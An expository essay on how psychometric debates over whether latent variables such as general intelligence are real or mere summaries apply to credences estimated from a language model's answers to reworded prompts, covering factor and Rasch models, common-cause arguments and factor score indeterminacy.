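# Realist and instrumentalist readings of latent variables, from psychometrics to the credences of language models

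## Latent variables, credences and prompt ensembles

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity in a statistical model that researchers infer from several quantities they do observe. Psychologists mostly treat intelligence, extraversion and depression this way. Researchers in psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with measurement, have spent more than a century developing techniques for estimating such variables, and have long disagreed about what the estimates represent. Some psychologists take intelligence to be a real attribute that causes people's answers to test questions. Others treat it as a convenient summary of the answers, or as a by-product of many interacting processes.

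The same dispute now arises for language models. Researchers ask a model the same question in several wordings and compute a single degree of belief from the answers. It is unclear whether that number represents anything inside the model.

### A short intelligence test

If a test contains a number series, a verbal analogy, a rotated shape and some mental arithmetic, people who solve one of these puzzles tend to solve the others. In 1904, Charles Spearman explained correlations of this sort by one variable on which people differ, general intelligence. This variable is latent, which means that psychologists don't observe it directly but infer it from observed responses, called its indicators. Here the indicators are the four answers.

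A latent variable accounts for the correlations between its indicators only if the indicators are statistically independent once the variable is held fixed. This condition is called local independence, and *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) describes latent variable analysis as a search for variables that satisfy it. Suppose, for example, that half of a group solves each of two puzzles with probability 0.9, the other half solves each with probability 0.3, and the two answers are independent within each half. Across the group, 60% solve each puzzle. If the answers were unrelated across the group, 36% would solve both, but 45% do, which is the average of 0.81 and 0.09. The answers correlate in the whole group only because it mixes stronger and weaker solvers.

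Two questions about the same reading passage would break the condition, since someone who misread the passage will probably miss both, however intelligent they are.

### The one-factor model and the Rasch model

For scores on a continuous scale, the standard formula is the one-factor model:

$$X_{ij} = \nu_j + \lambda_j\,\eta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

In this model, the score of person *i* on test *j* is a constant for that test (ν), plus the person's position on the latent variable (η) multiplied by the test's loading (λ), plus an error (ε) that is unrelated to the latent variable and to the errors on the other tests. The loading is how much the expected test score changes for each unit of the latent variable. With a loading of 2, someone one unit higher on η has an expected score two points higher.

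Nobody can check this equation for a single test, because η is unobserved. As Borsboom and colleagues explain, researchers have to check it indirectly, through what the model implies for all the indicators jointly. If every variable has a variance of one, the model implies that the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, give a correlation of 0.40. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, so the data can contradict the model.

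Right-or-wrong answers need a curve that stays between 0 and 1. The simplest is the model that Georg Rasch published in 1960:

$$P(X_{ij}=1 \mid \theta_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Here θ is the person's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, and the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. When the two are equal, the person has an even chance of answering correctly. The probability is 0.73 when ability is one unit above difficulty and 0.88 when it is two units above. The Rasch model treats all items as equally good at telling people apart, an assumption that *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) warns may fail in complicated tests. A common extension multiplies the difference by a slope for each item, which corresponds to the loading in the one-factor model.

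The scale is partly a convention. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Hence, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, researchers have to choose the origin and unit of an ability scale themselves.

### Reflective and formative models

In both formulas the answers depend on the latent variable. Psychometricians call such a model reflective. Borsboom and colleagues give the example of dominance, measured by a person's responses to statements about wanting power over others at work, making a good military leader and trying to control people. Dominant people are more inclined to agree with these statements, so differences in dominance precede differences in the answers.

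Their contrasting example is socioeconomic status. A sociologist records income, educational level and neighbourhood and combines them into one figure. A pay rise raises a person's status, and it would be odd to suppose that the status went up first and brought about the pay rise. A model of this kind, in which the latent variable depends on its indicators, is formative:

$$\eta_i = \gamma_1 X_{i1} + \gamma_2 X_{i2} + \gamma_3 X_{i3} + \zeta_i$$

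The γs are weights and ζ is a remainder. The formula does not require the indicators to correlate, so it is compatible with a well-paid plumber who left school at sixteen. If dominance statements did not correlate, however, that would be strong evidence against a reflective model of dominance.

A dominance score and a status score may each be a weighted sum of three observed numbers, and nobody could tell from the sum alone whether the observed numbers depend on the latent variable or the reverse.

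### Credence and next-token probability

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually written as a number between 0 and 1. Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, places it in the same family of attitudes as belief, disbelief and certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives the example of Sophia, who believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria more strongly than she believes that Vienna has more inhabitants than Budapest. A proposition is a way the world might be, and many sentences can express the same one. "Vienna is Austria's capital" and "The capital of Austria is Vienna" express the same proposition, so if Sophia is rational she has a single credence for both.

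A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given any text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?", the token "Yes" might have a probability of 0.75. This is the token's probability of coming next, and it may not be the model's credence that Fincher directed the film.

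Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, try to make this precise and meet a problem at each step. "Yes" is only one way to agree, so the probabilities of "yes", "sure", "absolutely" and similar words should be added together. The totals for agreement and denial then sum to less than one, because some probability goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". Dividing each total by their sum fixes this but discards "probably" and "unlikely", which do express an attitude to the proposition. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into one number. Even with a rule for doing so, one would still have to choose a wording, since "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can yield a different probability.

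The probabilities also depend on temperature, a user setting that sharpens or flattens them before the system draws a token. If "yes" and "no" are the only options and have probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes these to 0.73 and 0.27. Keeling and Street regard the temperature used in training, typically 1, as a defensible choice, so this is probably the least serious of the difficulties.

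A next-token probability is about how a text continues. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) observes that neither training on next-token prediction nor later tuning on people's preferences requires the probability of an answer to match how often that answer is right. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) also distinguish two sorts of randomness. A credence of 0.75 expresses uncertainty about the world, while variation among sampled answers comes from the random draw of tokens. To infer the credence from the sampled answers, they need an explicit assumption, "sampling faithfulness", that the distribution of sampled answers matches the credence. They think much of the research on sampled answers takes this for granted.

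One can also ask the model to print a percentage. This number may not match the token probabilities, so *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats it as a separate observation.

### Five prompts and one number

If the wording of a prompt changes a model's confidence score, an obvious remedy is to vary the wording and pool the results. A prompt ensemble is a set of differently worded prompts that ask a language model the same question. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), which credits Zollo and Zemel with the formal version, describes a procedure in which the model answers the original question and a number of paraphrases, each answer receives a confidence score, and the mean score is the ensemble's confidence. The idea is that rewording a question should not change an answer the model is sure of. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) similarly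 averages over five templates.

Rewording a prompt can matter a good deal. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), changing only the prompt shifted the confidence score by at least 0.2 for between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers, even though the answer stayed the same. Matta and colleagues asked one model about 1,500 facts, each in two paraphrases, and measured confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed. Confidence differed between the two paraphrases by 0.163 on average. When the model instead stated its confidence as a number, the gap was only 0.025, but this is weak evidence of stability because the stated numbers were almost all close to certainty. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) pools 20 rewordings of an instruction to a robot. The reworded instruction produced exactly the same movement in between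 10% and 43% of comparisons, depending on the set of tasks.

In an invented example, the proposition is that the Tagus is longer than the Ebro, and the probabilities cover only the answers "yes" and "no".

| Prompt | Probability of "yes" |
| --- | --- |
| Is the Tagus longer than the Ebro? | 0.62 |
| Is it true that the Tagus is longer than the Ebro? | 0.71 |
| Of the Tagus and the Ebro, is the Tagus the longer river? | 0.80 |
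| Does the Tagus exceed the Ebro in length? | 0.55 |
| Would an atlas list the Tagus as longer than the Ebro? | 0.77 |

The mean is 0.69. We can call this the ensemble credence, the single number estimated from a model's answers to a prompt ensemble. What, if anything, does it measure?

The mean, 0.69, is the chance of getting "yes" if one picks one of these five prompts at random and samples an answer at temperature 1. It depends on which prompts are in the set, and without the fourth it would be 0.73. Calling 0.69 the model's degree of belief about two rivers is a larger claim, which should also hold for prompts nobody has written yet.

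### Propositions in the place of persons

To put the question in psychometric terms, we have to decide what counts as the test-taker. In research on language models, this is usually the model itself. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, for example, the models are the examinees, the benchmark questions are the items, and the latent variable is ability.

When we estimate a single language model's credences, prompts take the place of test items and propositions take the place of persons.

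| Intelligence test | Credence of a language model |
| --- | --- |
| Persons, who differ in intelligence | Propositions, which differ in the model's credence |
| Test items | Prompts |
| A person's answer to an item | The model's answer to a prompt about a proposition |
| Difficulty of an item | A prompt's general pull towards "no" |
| Loading of an item | How strongly answers to a prompt respond to differences in credence |

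Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use this arrangement. They put 16 prompts to each model about each of 500 cases in a given field. In one field the cases are patients, and the proposition is that the patient has chronic kidney disease. They fit the statistical model separately for each language model and each field. For a prompt *j* that asks for a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

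$$\text{logit}\,P(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z)$$

where *z* is the latent credence and the logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). This is the Rasch model with a slope, and the logit of the credence stands where ability stood. The answers to different prompts are independent given *z*, which is local independence again. It would fail if, say, two prompts shared a phrase that pushed the model towards "yes" for reasons unrelated to the case. Smolin and Wilder also give the scale an anchor that ability scales lack: they require that, on average, the probability the model reports equals *z*.

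The arrangement needs many propositions. From the Tagus question alone, nobody can tell whether the fourth prompt lowers the answer to every question or whether 0.55 is nearer the truth about this proposition than the other four figures. Suppose the same five prompts, put to the model about a second pair of rivers, give 0.14, 0.20, 0.29, 0.11 and 0.25. The fourth prompt again gives the lowest answer, and on the logit scale all five answers are about 2.3 lower than for the Tagus question. We would expect this pattern if a single quantity differed between the two propositions and each prompt added its own constant to it.

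Language models avoid one difficulty of psychological testing. Suppose that people at John's level of intelligence solve an item with probability 0.70. As Borsboom and colleagues explain, this could mean that John himself would succeed in 70% of attempts, or that 70% of the people at his level always succeed and the other 30% never do. To find out which, a researcher would have to test John repeatedly and wipe his memory between attempts. A language model can be tested repeatedly from an empty context, so 0.62 is a probability for one model, one prompt and one proposition.

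Borsboom and colleagues stress that a model of differences between persons does not show how any one person arrives at an answer. Likewise, a model of differences between propositions does not show what computation produces the answer about the Tagus. Each of the five prompts also creates a separate instance, which Smolin and Wilder define as a language model together with the particular text in its context window. Anyone who says that the model has one credence must therefore explain what the five instances share.

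Psychometrics suggests three interpretations of the 0.69. On a realist reading, it estimates something that exists in the language model independently of the measurement and causes all five answers. On an instrumentalist reading, it summarizes the five answers and helps predict the answer to a sixth prompt, but need not represent anything further. It could also result from many parts of the network that overlap or influence one another, so that the answers rise and fall together without a single quantity causing them all.

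## The realist position: the latent variable exists and causes the answers

A psychologist might fit a one-factor model to four test scores and then tell John that he is more intelligent than most people. Borsboom and colleagues argue that nobody can consistently move from the equation to this claim about John without assuming that intelligence exists independently of the test. They also put a strict limit on what intelligence, understood this way, could cause, and realists have argued about that limit since.

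### From the equation to the person

Psychologists use the term "latent variable" for two things. The first is the symbol η in the one-factor model, or θ in the Rasch model, which Borsboom and colleagues call the formal latent variable. Whatever follows from the equations alone is mathematics and would hold even if nobody had taken a test. The second is the number a psychologist computes from a person's answers, usually a weighted sum. Borsboom and colleagues call this the operational latent variable and point out that it is not latent, since anyone with the answers and the weights can calculate it.

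Textbooks call the weighted sum of a person's answers an estimate of the latent variable, which is written as a Greek letter. A psychologist uses an IQ score to estimate John's intelligence, so someone has to explain what the letter refers to in the world. Borsboom and colleagues consider three answers to this ontological question. Realists hold that the latent variable exists whether or not anyone measures it. Constructivists hold that the human mind constructs it, and operationalists hold that there is nothing beyond the weighted sum.

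### Why a weighted sum is not enough

Operationalism comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who in 1927 identified the meaning of a concept with the operations that scientists use to measure it. On this view, psychological tests with different items measure different things by definition, because the items are part of the operations.

Borsboom and colleagues apply this to a test with three items, *a*, *b* and *c*. Psychologists would ordinarily say that if all three items measure one variable, then *a* and *b* measure it, and so do *b* and *c*. An operationalist has to say that *a* and *b* measure one variable while *b* and *c* measure another. The operationalist therefore cannot even state the claim that the whole test measures one variable, which psychologists routinely check against data. Adaptive testing would make no sense either, because a computer picks each item based on earlier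 answers, so two people may share few items and still receive scores on the same scale.

The same argument applies to prompts. An operationalist must treat the two Tagus means, 0.69 with the fourth prompt and 0.73 without it, as values of two different quantities, and so cannot say that one is a more accurate estimate of a single credence than the other.

Instrumentalism is similar to this view but milder. Borsboom and colleagues accept using latent variables to summarize data, but they ask why an instrumentalist would use the weights from a factor model. Suppose one test has a loading of 0.8, another has a loading of 0.5, and all variances are one. The usual estimate of the factor multiplies each test score by the test's loading divided by its error variance, so the test with the higher loading counts about 3.3 times as much. This makes sense if one underlying variable affects the scores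 on both tests and one test has less noise. If there is no such variable, equal weights would also give a summary.

They conclude that an instrumentalist can defend any particular weighting only ad hoc. This seems a little too strong. Someone who wants to predict school grades has a good reason to choose the weights that predict grades best, though these will generally differ from the factor model's weights.

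### Something to be wrong about

Suppose John's weighted sum is higher than Jane's, and the psychologist concludes that he is more intelligent. According to the model, this conclusion could be wrong, and we can calculate how likely such mistakes are. Suppose there are four tests, each with a loading of 1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and Jane is half a unit above John on η. Her expected total is 2 points higher than his, but the error in the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so John will score higher about 24% of the time.

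Borsboom and colleagues argue that a mistake is possible only if there is "something to be wrong about", in this case a fact about whether John or Jane is more intelligent. If intelligence were just the total score, John would be more intelligent than Jane whenever his total was higher, and the 24% would not be an error rate.

They extend the argument to estimation in general. An estimate of a loading or an ability can be wrong only if there is a true value, and if there were none, statisticians ought to talk of "parameter determination" instead. They don't think Bayesian statistics avoids the need for a true value. A Bayesian starts from a probability distribution over the possible values of a parameter, and because the probabilities add up to one, she is certain that the true value is among them.

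Realism is consistent with researchers' admission that all their models are false. A model might assume that intelligence follows a normal distribution when it doesn't, in which case some other model is the true one. The constructivist, however, has to replace truth with something weaker, such as empirical adequacy, which means that the model fits every observable pattern of answers.

Borsboom and colleagues think that taking "true" to mean only "fits the data" leads to an odd result. Some models with one latent variable imply exactly the same variances and covariances as models with two correlated latent variables. Under that definition, assuming that one of these models is true is the same as assuming that the other is. A researcher could therefore estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming that there is only one. Borsboom and colleagues grant that this need not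 bother constructivists, who never took the two variables to be real.

### Realism about entities and realism about theories

Entity realism is the view that at least some of the unobservable things in scientific theories exist. Theory realism is the view that the theories are true or false, and realists usually take a theory to be true if it matches the world. A physicist can believe in electrons while regarding theories about them as useful idealizations, but it is hard to see how a theory of electrons could be true if there were no electrons.

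Borsboom and colleagues find both kinds of realism in the use of latent variable models. The arguments about error, estimation and true models support theory realism. Their argument for entity realism starts from the choice of a reflective model over a formative one. A psychologist models questionnaire answers as depending on dominance because she thinks people are already dominant or submissive before they answer, not because the statistics require it. A formative index, such as one of socioeconomic status, requires no such assumption and may predict health quite well without representing anything beyond its components. Smolin and Wilder's formula for prompts has the reflective form, so by this argument anyone who adopts it treats the credence as prior to the answers.

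These arguments concern what researchers assume when they use the models. Borsboom and colleagues say they have shown that realism is the natural interpretation, without claiming that it is the only one, and they leave it to constructivists to work out an alternative. They also don't think that a good fit obliges anyone to believe in a latent variable, since a model can fit data that no such variable produced. They compare the assumption that the variable exists to the assumption that a sample is random, which statisticians make constantly even though it is rarely true.

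Hood (2008), in *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics*, agrees that psychometric practice requires treating abilities as real, whatever philosophy a psychometrician professes. His later article, *Psychological Measurement and Methodological Realism*, argues that choosing a reflective model requires a weaker commitment. Peterson's *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences* reports his argument that such a model is a hypothesis, which a researcher can propose and test without believing. The researcher need only accept that evidence could, in principle, justify belief in an unobservable entity, a position Hood calls minimal epistemic realism. He still thinks that a researcher who goes on to estimate people's abilities is committed to believing that those abilities exist.

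Peterson accepts the first part of this as a correction of Borsboom and colleagues but rejects even minimal epistemic realism, arguing that it leads to inconsistent beliefs when competing models fit the same data. The correction may be smaller than it looks, because Borsboom and colleagues had already treated their realism as an assumption of the model, not a result.

### The latent variable as a common cause

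If the latent variable exists, it must be related to the answers somehow, and Borsboom and colleagues regard causation as the natural candidate. The latent variable would be a common cause of the answers, which would correlate because it influences each of them. Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017) defend this reading in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model* against psychologists who take the factor to be just the variance that the answers share.

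Realists begin with explanation. In 2014 Caspi and colleagues analysed ten common mental disorders and concluded that a general factor, which they named *p*, is common to all of them, alongside three narrower factors. If *p* is a common cause of the disorders, it explains why people with one often have another. It cannot explain this if it is just the variance the disorders share, because nothing causes itself. In the model's diagram, the arrow from *p* to a disorder would then mean that the disorder is part of *p*, as boys are part of the set of people.

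Van Bork and colleagues also ask why shared variance in particular should matter. Eating vegetables and avoiding sugar are both indicators of a healthy diet, and they probably correlate. But one person may eat vegetables because she has a large garden, and another may avoid sugar because his parents are strict. A factor model would put the effects of the garden and the parents into the error terms, although both affect how healthily these people eat. Discarding what is unique to each indicator makes sense if the aim is to measure a common cause, since a common cause shows up only in what the indicators share.

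They make a similar point about local independence. A realist has a reason to require it, because a common cause implies it provided nothing else connects the indicators. Data can be summarized without it, as in principal component analysis, which compresses many variables into a few.

I find the argument from shared variance the most convincing of these, because it gives us reason to doubt some factor models as well as to interpret others causally.

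Van Bork and colleagues accept that correlations alone cannot establish a common cause. Ideally, one would change the latent variable and see whether the answers change, but it is hard to manipulate something nobody can observe. A large amount of alcohol, for example, would probably lower someone's test score, but it would be unclear whether it had lowered their intelligence or interfered with the answers directly. Changing an indicator can be more informative, because on a common-cause model the other indicators stay the same, whereas on a network model, in which indicators influence one another, some of the others should change too. Van Bork and colleagues also allow that a psychologist may use general intelligence to predict success at school without settling whether it exists.

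### Einstein and the fruit fly

Borsboom and colleagues deny that a standard factor model supports causal claims about one person, such as the common claim that Einstein could not have come up with E = mc² without extraordinary intelligence.

They think the model can support the claim that a difference between groups of people on the latent variable causes a difference in their expected answers. This claim meets John Stuart Mill's conditions for causation: the two differences go together, the difference in the latent variable comes first, and without it the expected answers would not differ. They acknowledge some danger of circularity, because psychologists can seldom identify a latent variable except through its indicators.

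The model assigns Einstein one fixed value of η, so η cannot vary together with his answers. Borsboom and colleagues suspect that the obvious reply, that he would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent, is really a comparison between people. "If Einstein had had John's intelligence, he would have scored lower" seems to mean only that Einstein scores higher than John because he is more intelligent than John. We also agree that Einstein would have failed the test with the intelligence of a fruit fly, but that is because we know how humans differ from fruit flies. This knowledge tells us nothing about how Einstein's mind works.

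A difference in height has the same effect whether it is between two people or between two states of one person. If Einstein had worn platform shoes, for example, he could have reached the same library shelves as a taller person. Nobody has shown that differences in intelligence work this way. For a language model, the counterpart of the platform shoes would be an intervention on its internals while it answers questions about a single proposition.

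Borsboom and colleagues then describe Einstein answering a test item that asks him to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads it, holds it in working memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, remembers Fibonacci and writes 13. Intelligence is not one of these steps. One could use the word as shorthand for them, as one might explain a thermometer reading by the temperature. But different thermometer readings all come from the same process, while two equally intelligent people, John and Peter, may miss the same item for different reasons. John may have trouble remembering a series of patterns, and Peter imagining rotations.

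Simulations by the psychometrician Peter Molenaar, which Hood describes, show how much a model of the differences between people can differ from models of the individuals. Molenaar generated data for a population in which each simulated person followed a different factor model, with up to four factors. A one-factor model nevertheless fitted the differences between people well. In a second simulation, he gave each person a score from the population model and a score from a model of that person's own data over time. The correlations between these scores were low, and some were negative.

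Borsboom and colleagues therefore sort latent variables by what happens within individuals. They call a variable locally homogeneous if it varies within one person along the same dimension on which people differ, as mood may from day to day. A variable is locally heterogeneous if its structure differs between people, as distress might, with one dimension in some people and several in others. They call a perfectly stable trait locally irrelevant, because it does not vary within a person and so accounts only for differences between people. If such a trait is real, they suggest, it is an emergent property of the population. They find it embarrassing that psychologists cannot say with confidence which description fits intelligence.

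### Weinberger's objection

In 2015 Weinberger argued that this halfway position is unstable. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) sets out the objection and replies to it. Weinberger uses Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which causal claims are about the results of interventions. In this theory, a variable that is a cause in a population must be a cause in at least one part of it, and Weinberger takes the parts to be individual people. If so, only locally homogeneous variables could be causes, and anyone who says that differences in general intelligence cause differences in IQ scores must also accept that changing at least one person's intelligence would change that person's scores in the way the model predicts.

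Borsboom replies that a position on a latent variable is relative. If general intelligence is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a score of 1 means that John is above 84% of the population. Smoking is different, because whether John smokes doesn't depend on what anyone else does. We could change John's score from 1 to 0 by making him less intelligent, or by making everyone else more intelligent until the population mean is 1 on the original scale. In the second case, his test score, which is also expressed relative to the population, falls as the model predicts even though he hasn't changed.

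Borsboom thinks we reason this way about rankings all the time. Vincenzo Nibali received the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first. If he had finished second, he would not have received it, and he could have finished second simply because someone else rode faster.

The reply shows that a causal reading can be consistent without causes inside individuals, but it gives up much of what makes realism attractive. Although John's rank exists independently of any test, it depends on other people. Borsboom says that if everyone else died, it would no longer mean anything to say that John would have scored lower had his position on the factor been lower. He does not find this interpretation plausible. Researchers look for genes for intelligence and study the effect of antidepressants on depression, and he thinks these projects hardly make sense if the variables only describe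 differences between people.

### General intelligence as a relation between people

Hood accepts the limit and applies it to *g*, the general factor of intelligence. He argues that *g* makes sense only as a relation between individuals and is not an attribute that causes anything within an individual. Part of his reason is that psychologists regard mental ability as stable, and usually attribute a difference in someone's scores on the same test taken twice to measurement error. That leaves no variation within the person for a factor model to explain. Hood quotes the intelligence researcher Arthur Jensen, who held that one could in theory study intelligence in a single person, as Ebbinghaus studied memory, but that nobody could have discovered *g* that way.

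Psychologists often write as if *g* were inside people. Hood points out that a clinical report on an IQ test may explain a child's result by that child's intelligence. The model behind the test doesn't justify this. He adds that even if the same one-factor model fitted the whole population and every individual in it, this would only show that the population data and the individual data have the same structure. One would need separate evidence that the same attribute produced both.

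Hood nevertheless thinks that models of *g* constrain theories of how individuals think. Such a theory may contain nothing called general intelligence, but it must be compatible with the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others.

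## The instrumentalist position: the latent variable is a summary

Borsboom and colleagues concede that a latent variable model can fit data that no latent variable produced. Opponents of realism start from this concession and point out that very different models often fit the same answers, and that even a model everyone accepts does not fully determine people's positions on the latent variable. If so, it may be wiser to use latent variables without believing they exist.

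### Operationalism, instrumentalism and constructivism

Suppose a new intelligence test ranks people a little differently from the old one. An operationalist has to say that the two tests measure different things. An instrumentalist asks which test predicts school grades better. A constructivist can keep one concept of intelligence for both tests as long as the concept fits all the observations. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds a sophisticated version of constructivism. The boundaries between these positions are not sharp. Borsboom and colleagues, for example, count operationalism as a kind of constructivism.

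In 1948 the psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl drew a related distinction between two kinds of theoretical term. An intervening variable is shorthand for a relation between observations and adds nothing to them. A hypothetical construct is a supposed thing or process that nobody has observed and that may not exist. The average of five answers is an intervening variable, whereas a belief stored in a network's weights would be a hypothetical construct.

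Psychologists sometimes compute a summary of test scores but describe it as a cause. Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, gives the Big Five as an example. Researchers who run a principal component analysis on a large set of personality subtests often find these five components, each of which is a weighted sum of the subtest scores. Leading personality researchers nevertheless described them as biologically based tendencies with causal powers. They also tried confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether a factor model specified in advance fits the data. When a five-factor model did not fit, they concluded that the method had serious problems.

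Borsboom objects that a weighted sum cannot cause the scores that go into it. An instrumentalist would agree, but add that the five sums may still describe personality concisely.

### Coin tosses that fit the Rasch model

In 1978 Wood had people toss coins and treated each toss as the answer to a test item. Borsboom and colleagues report that the results fit the Rasch model perfectly. They fit because every toss has a 0.5 probability of heads, which is the probability the model gives when a person's ability equals the item's difficulty.

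If a test consists of tossing ten coins and heads counts as correct, someone who tosses eight heads gets an estimated ability of about 1.4 and someone who tosses three gets about −0.8, even though neither has any skill at tossing heads.

The coin example is weaker than it looks, because the model fits only by giving everybody the same ability. A psychologist would find almost no variation in ability between people, and no correlation between success on one coin and success on another, whereas answers to intelligence test questions do correlate. The equivalent for a language model would be a program that ignores the question and prints "yes" half the time. It would fit the Rasch model with a credence of 0.5 in every proposition, and the lack of any difference between propositions would show that it was ignoring the question.

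### A common cause for any set of answers

Correlated answers need a different argument. *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?* (Suppes and Zanotti, 1981) starts from the usual practice of explaining correlations by common causes. For instance, fever and headaches go together, so doctors look for a disease that produces both. Such a disease should satisfy local independence.

They then prove that, for any number of two-valued observed variables, a latent variable satisfying this condition exists if and only if the observed variables have a joint probability distribution, meaning a probability for every combination of their values. Such a distribution always exists when the same people answer every item on a test, because one can count how many people gave each combination of answers.

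The proof shows how to build the variable. In the earlier example of two puzzles, 45% of the group solve both, 15% solve only the first, 15% solve only the second and 25% solve neither. Number these four subgroups 1 to 4. Everybody in a subgroup solves the same puzzles, so the results don't correlate within it, and the subgroup number satisfies local independence. The original division into stronger and weaker solvers also satisfies it. Suppes (1988), in *Probabilistic Causality in Space and Time*, restates the result and notes that one can always construct the common cause so that it determines every answer exactly.

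The condition about joint distributions excludes some cases. For example, three variables cannot all have correlations of −1 with each other, because if X always disagrees with Y and Y always disagrees with Z, then X and Z must agree. For three variables with the values 1 and −1 and a mean of zero, Suppes and Zanotti show that a joint distribution exists exactly when the sum of the three correlations is at least −1 and at most 1 plus twice the smallest correlation. Cases with no joint distribution matter in quantum mechanics, but they do not arise when one person answers all the questions.

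The artificial variable is even easier to find for a language model. The model samples its answer to each prompt separately, so its answers about a given proposition are independent. A variable that numbers 500 propositions from 1 to 500 therefore satisfies local independence, though nobody would call it a credence.

Suppes and Zanotti themselves say that the artificial character of the constructed cause severely limits its scientific interest. A realist can add that actual measurement models require much more than local independence. In the formula that Smolin and Wilder use, each proposition has a single number, and the probability of "yes" must follow a prescribed curve as that number rises. With 16 yes-or-no prompts and 500 propositions, the model must reproduce 8,000 probabilities from 532 numbers (one credence per proposition and two constants per prompt), a test that a list of labels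 would not pass.

How much a latent variable model restricts the data depends on the number of indicators. Two normally distributed test scores that correlate 0.49 could always have a common cause, because a variable that correlates 0.7 with each would account for the whole correlation. The correlation between two tests therefore can't be evidence against a common cause, but the correlations among four tests can.

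### Five factors or six types

A factor model assumes that people differ in degree, whereas a latent profile model assumes that they belong to distinct types, each with its own average score on every test, and that the scores are unrelated within a type. Borsboom and colleagues cite a proof that a model with *p* profiles implies the same means, variances and covariances as a model with *p* − 1 continuous factors. Factor analysts therefore can't tell from the covariances they use whether the Big Five are five continuous factors or six types of people.

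The simplest case has two types and one factor. Suppose half the population has a value of 1 on η and the other half has a value of −1. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1, just as if η followed a standard normal distribution, so two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 correlate 0.40 on either assumption. The averages of two types lie on a line, those of three types lie in a plane, and those of six types need at most five dimensions.

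Realists can reply that the data include more than covariances. If the errors are normally distributed, a model with two equally common types gives two humps in the distribution of scores on a test with a loading of 0.8, while a model with a normally distributed factor gives one. But many test items have lower loadings, and with a loading of 0.5 both models give a single hump.

Both models contain a latent variable, so their equivalence doesn't cast doubt on its existence. But it does mean that fitting a factor model to correlations isn't enough to show what the factor is like. Similarly, if a language model simply sorted propositions into accepted and rejected, its answers to different prompts could correlate exactly as they would if it had finely graded credences.

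### Scores that the model leaves open

Even if everyone agrees on a one-factor model and knows the exact loadings, a person's test scores do not determine their position on the factor. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, traces this problem to Wilson's review of Spearman's 1927 book. Wilson noticed that several different variables could serve equally well as Spearman's general intelligence.

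The problem arises because the model has more unknowns than equations. With five tests, each person has five scores, which the model explains with six unobserved quantities: one factor and five errors.

The best anyone can do is estimate the factor by a weighted sum of the scores. If the factor and the tests all have a variance of one, the general formula that Peeters gives for the squared correlation between the factor and this estimate reduces, for a single factor, to

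$$R^2 = \frac{t}{1+t}, \qquad t = \sum_j \frac{\lambda_j^2}{1-\lambda_j^2}$$

Here λ² is the share of a test's variance that comes from the factor and 1 − λ² is the share that comes from error, so *t* is the sum of the tests' signal-to-noise ratios. Five tests with loadings of 0.5 have a *t* of 1.67 and an *R*² of 0.625.

The estimate cannot be the factor, because its variance is only *R*² and the model requires a variance of one. Adding to each person's estimate a random number with variance 1 − *R*², unrelated to the test scores, gives a set of scores that meets every requirement of the model. Subtracting the same numbers instead gives a second set that also meets them. The two sets share the estimate and have opposite random parts, so their correlation is *R*² − (1 − *R*²), or 2*R*² − 1. Louis Guttman proposed this quantity, the lowest possible correlation between two sets of scores that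 meet the model's requirements, as an index of indeterminacy.

| Loading of each of five tests | *R*² | Lowest correlation between two admissible sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.49 | −0.02 |

With loadings of 0.5, the estimate correlates 0.79 with the factor, which most psychologists would probably find respectable. But if John's estimate is 0.6 and his random number is 0.61, one set of scores adds the random number and puts him at 1.21, above 89% of the population, while the other subtracts it and puts him at −0.01, almost exactly average.

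The added numbers could be people's rescaled heights instead of the output of a random number generator, provided that height is normally distributed and unrelated to the five test scores. The result would be an admissible set of scores on general intelligence that correlates 0.61 with height.

Waller (2023) complains in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy* that few textbooks mention indeterminacy, so many researchers don't know about it. *Factor Indeterminacy as Metrological Uncertainty* (2019) treats indeterminacy as a form of measurement uncertainty and argues that it threatens the validity of psychological measurement because it blurs the link between a factor and the concept it is supposed to represent. The height example shows this blurring, since intelligence and a mixture of intelligence and height satisfy the model's equations equally well.

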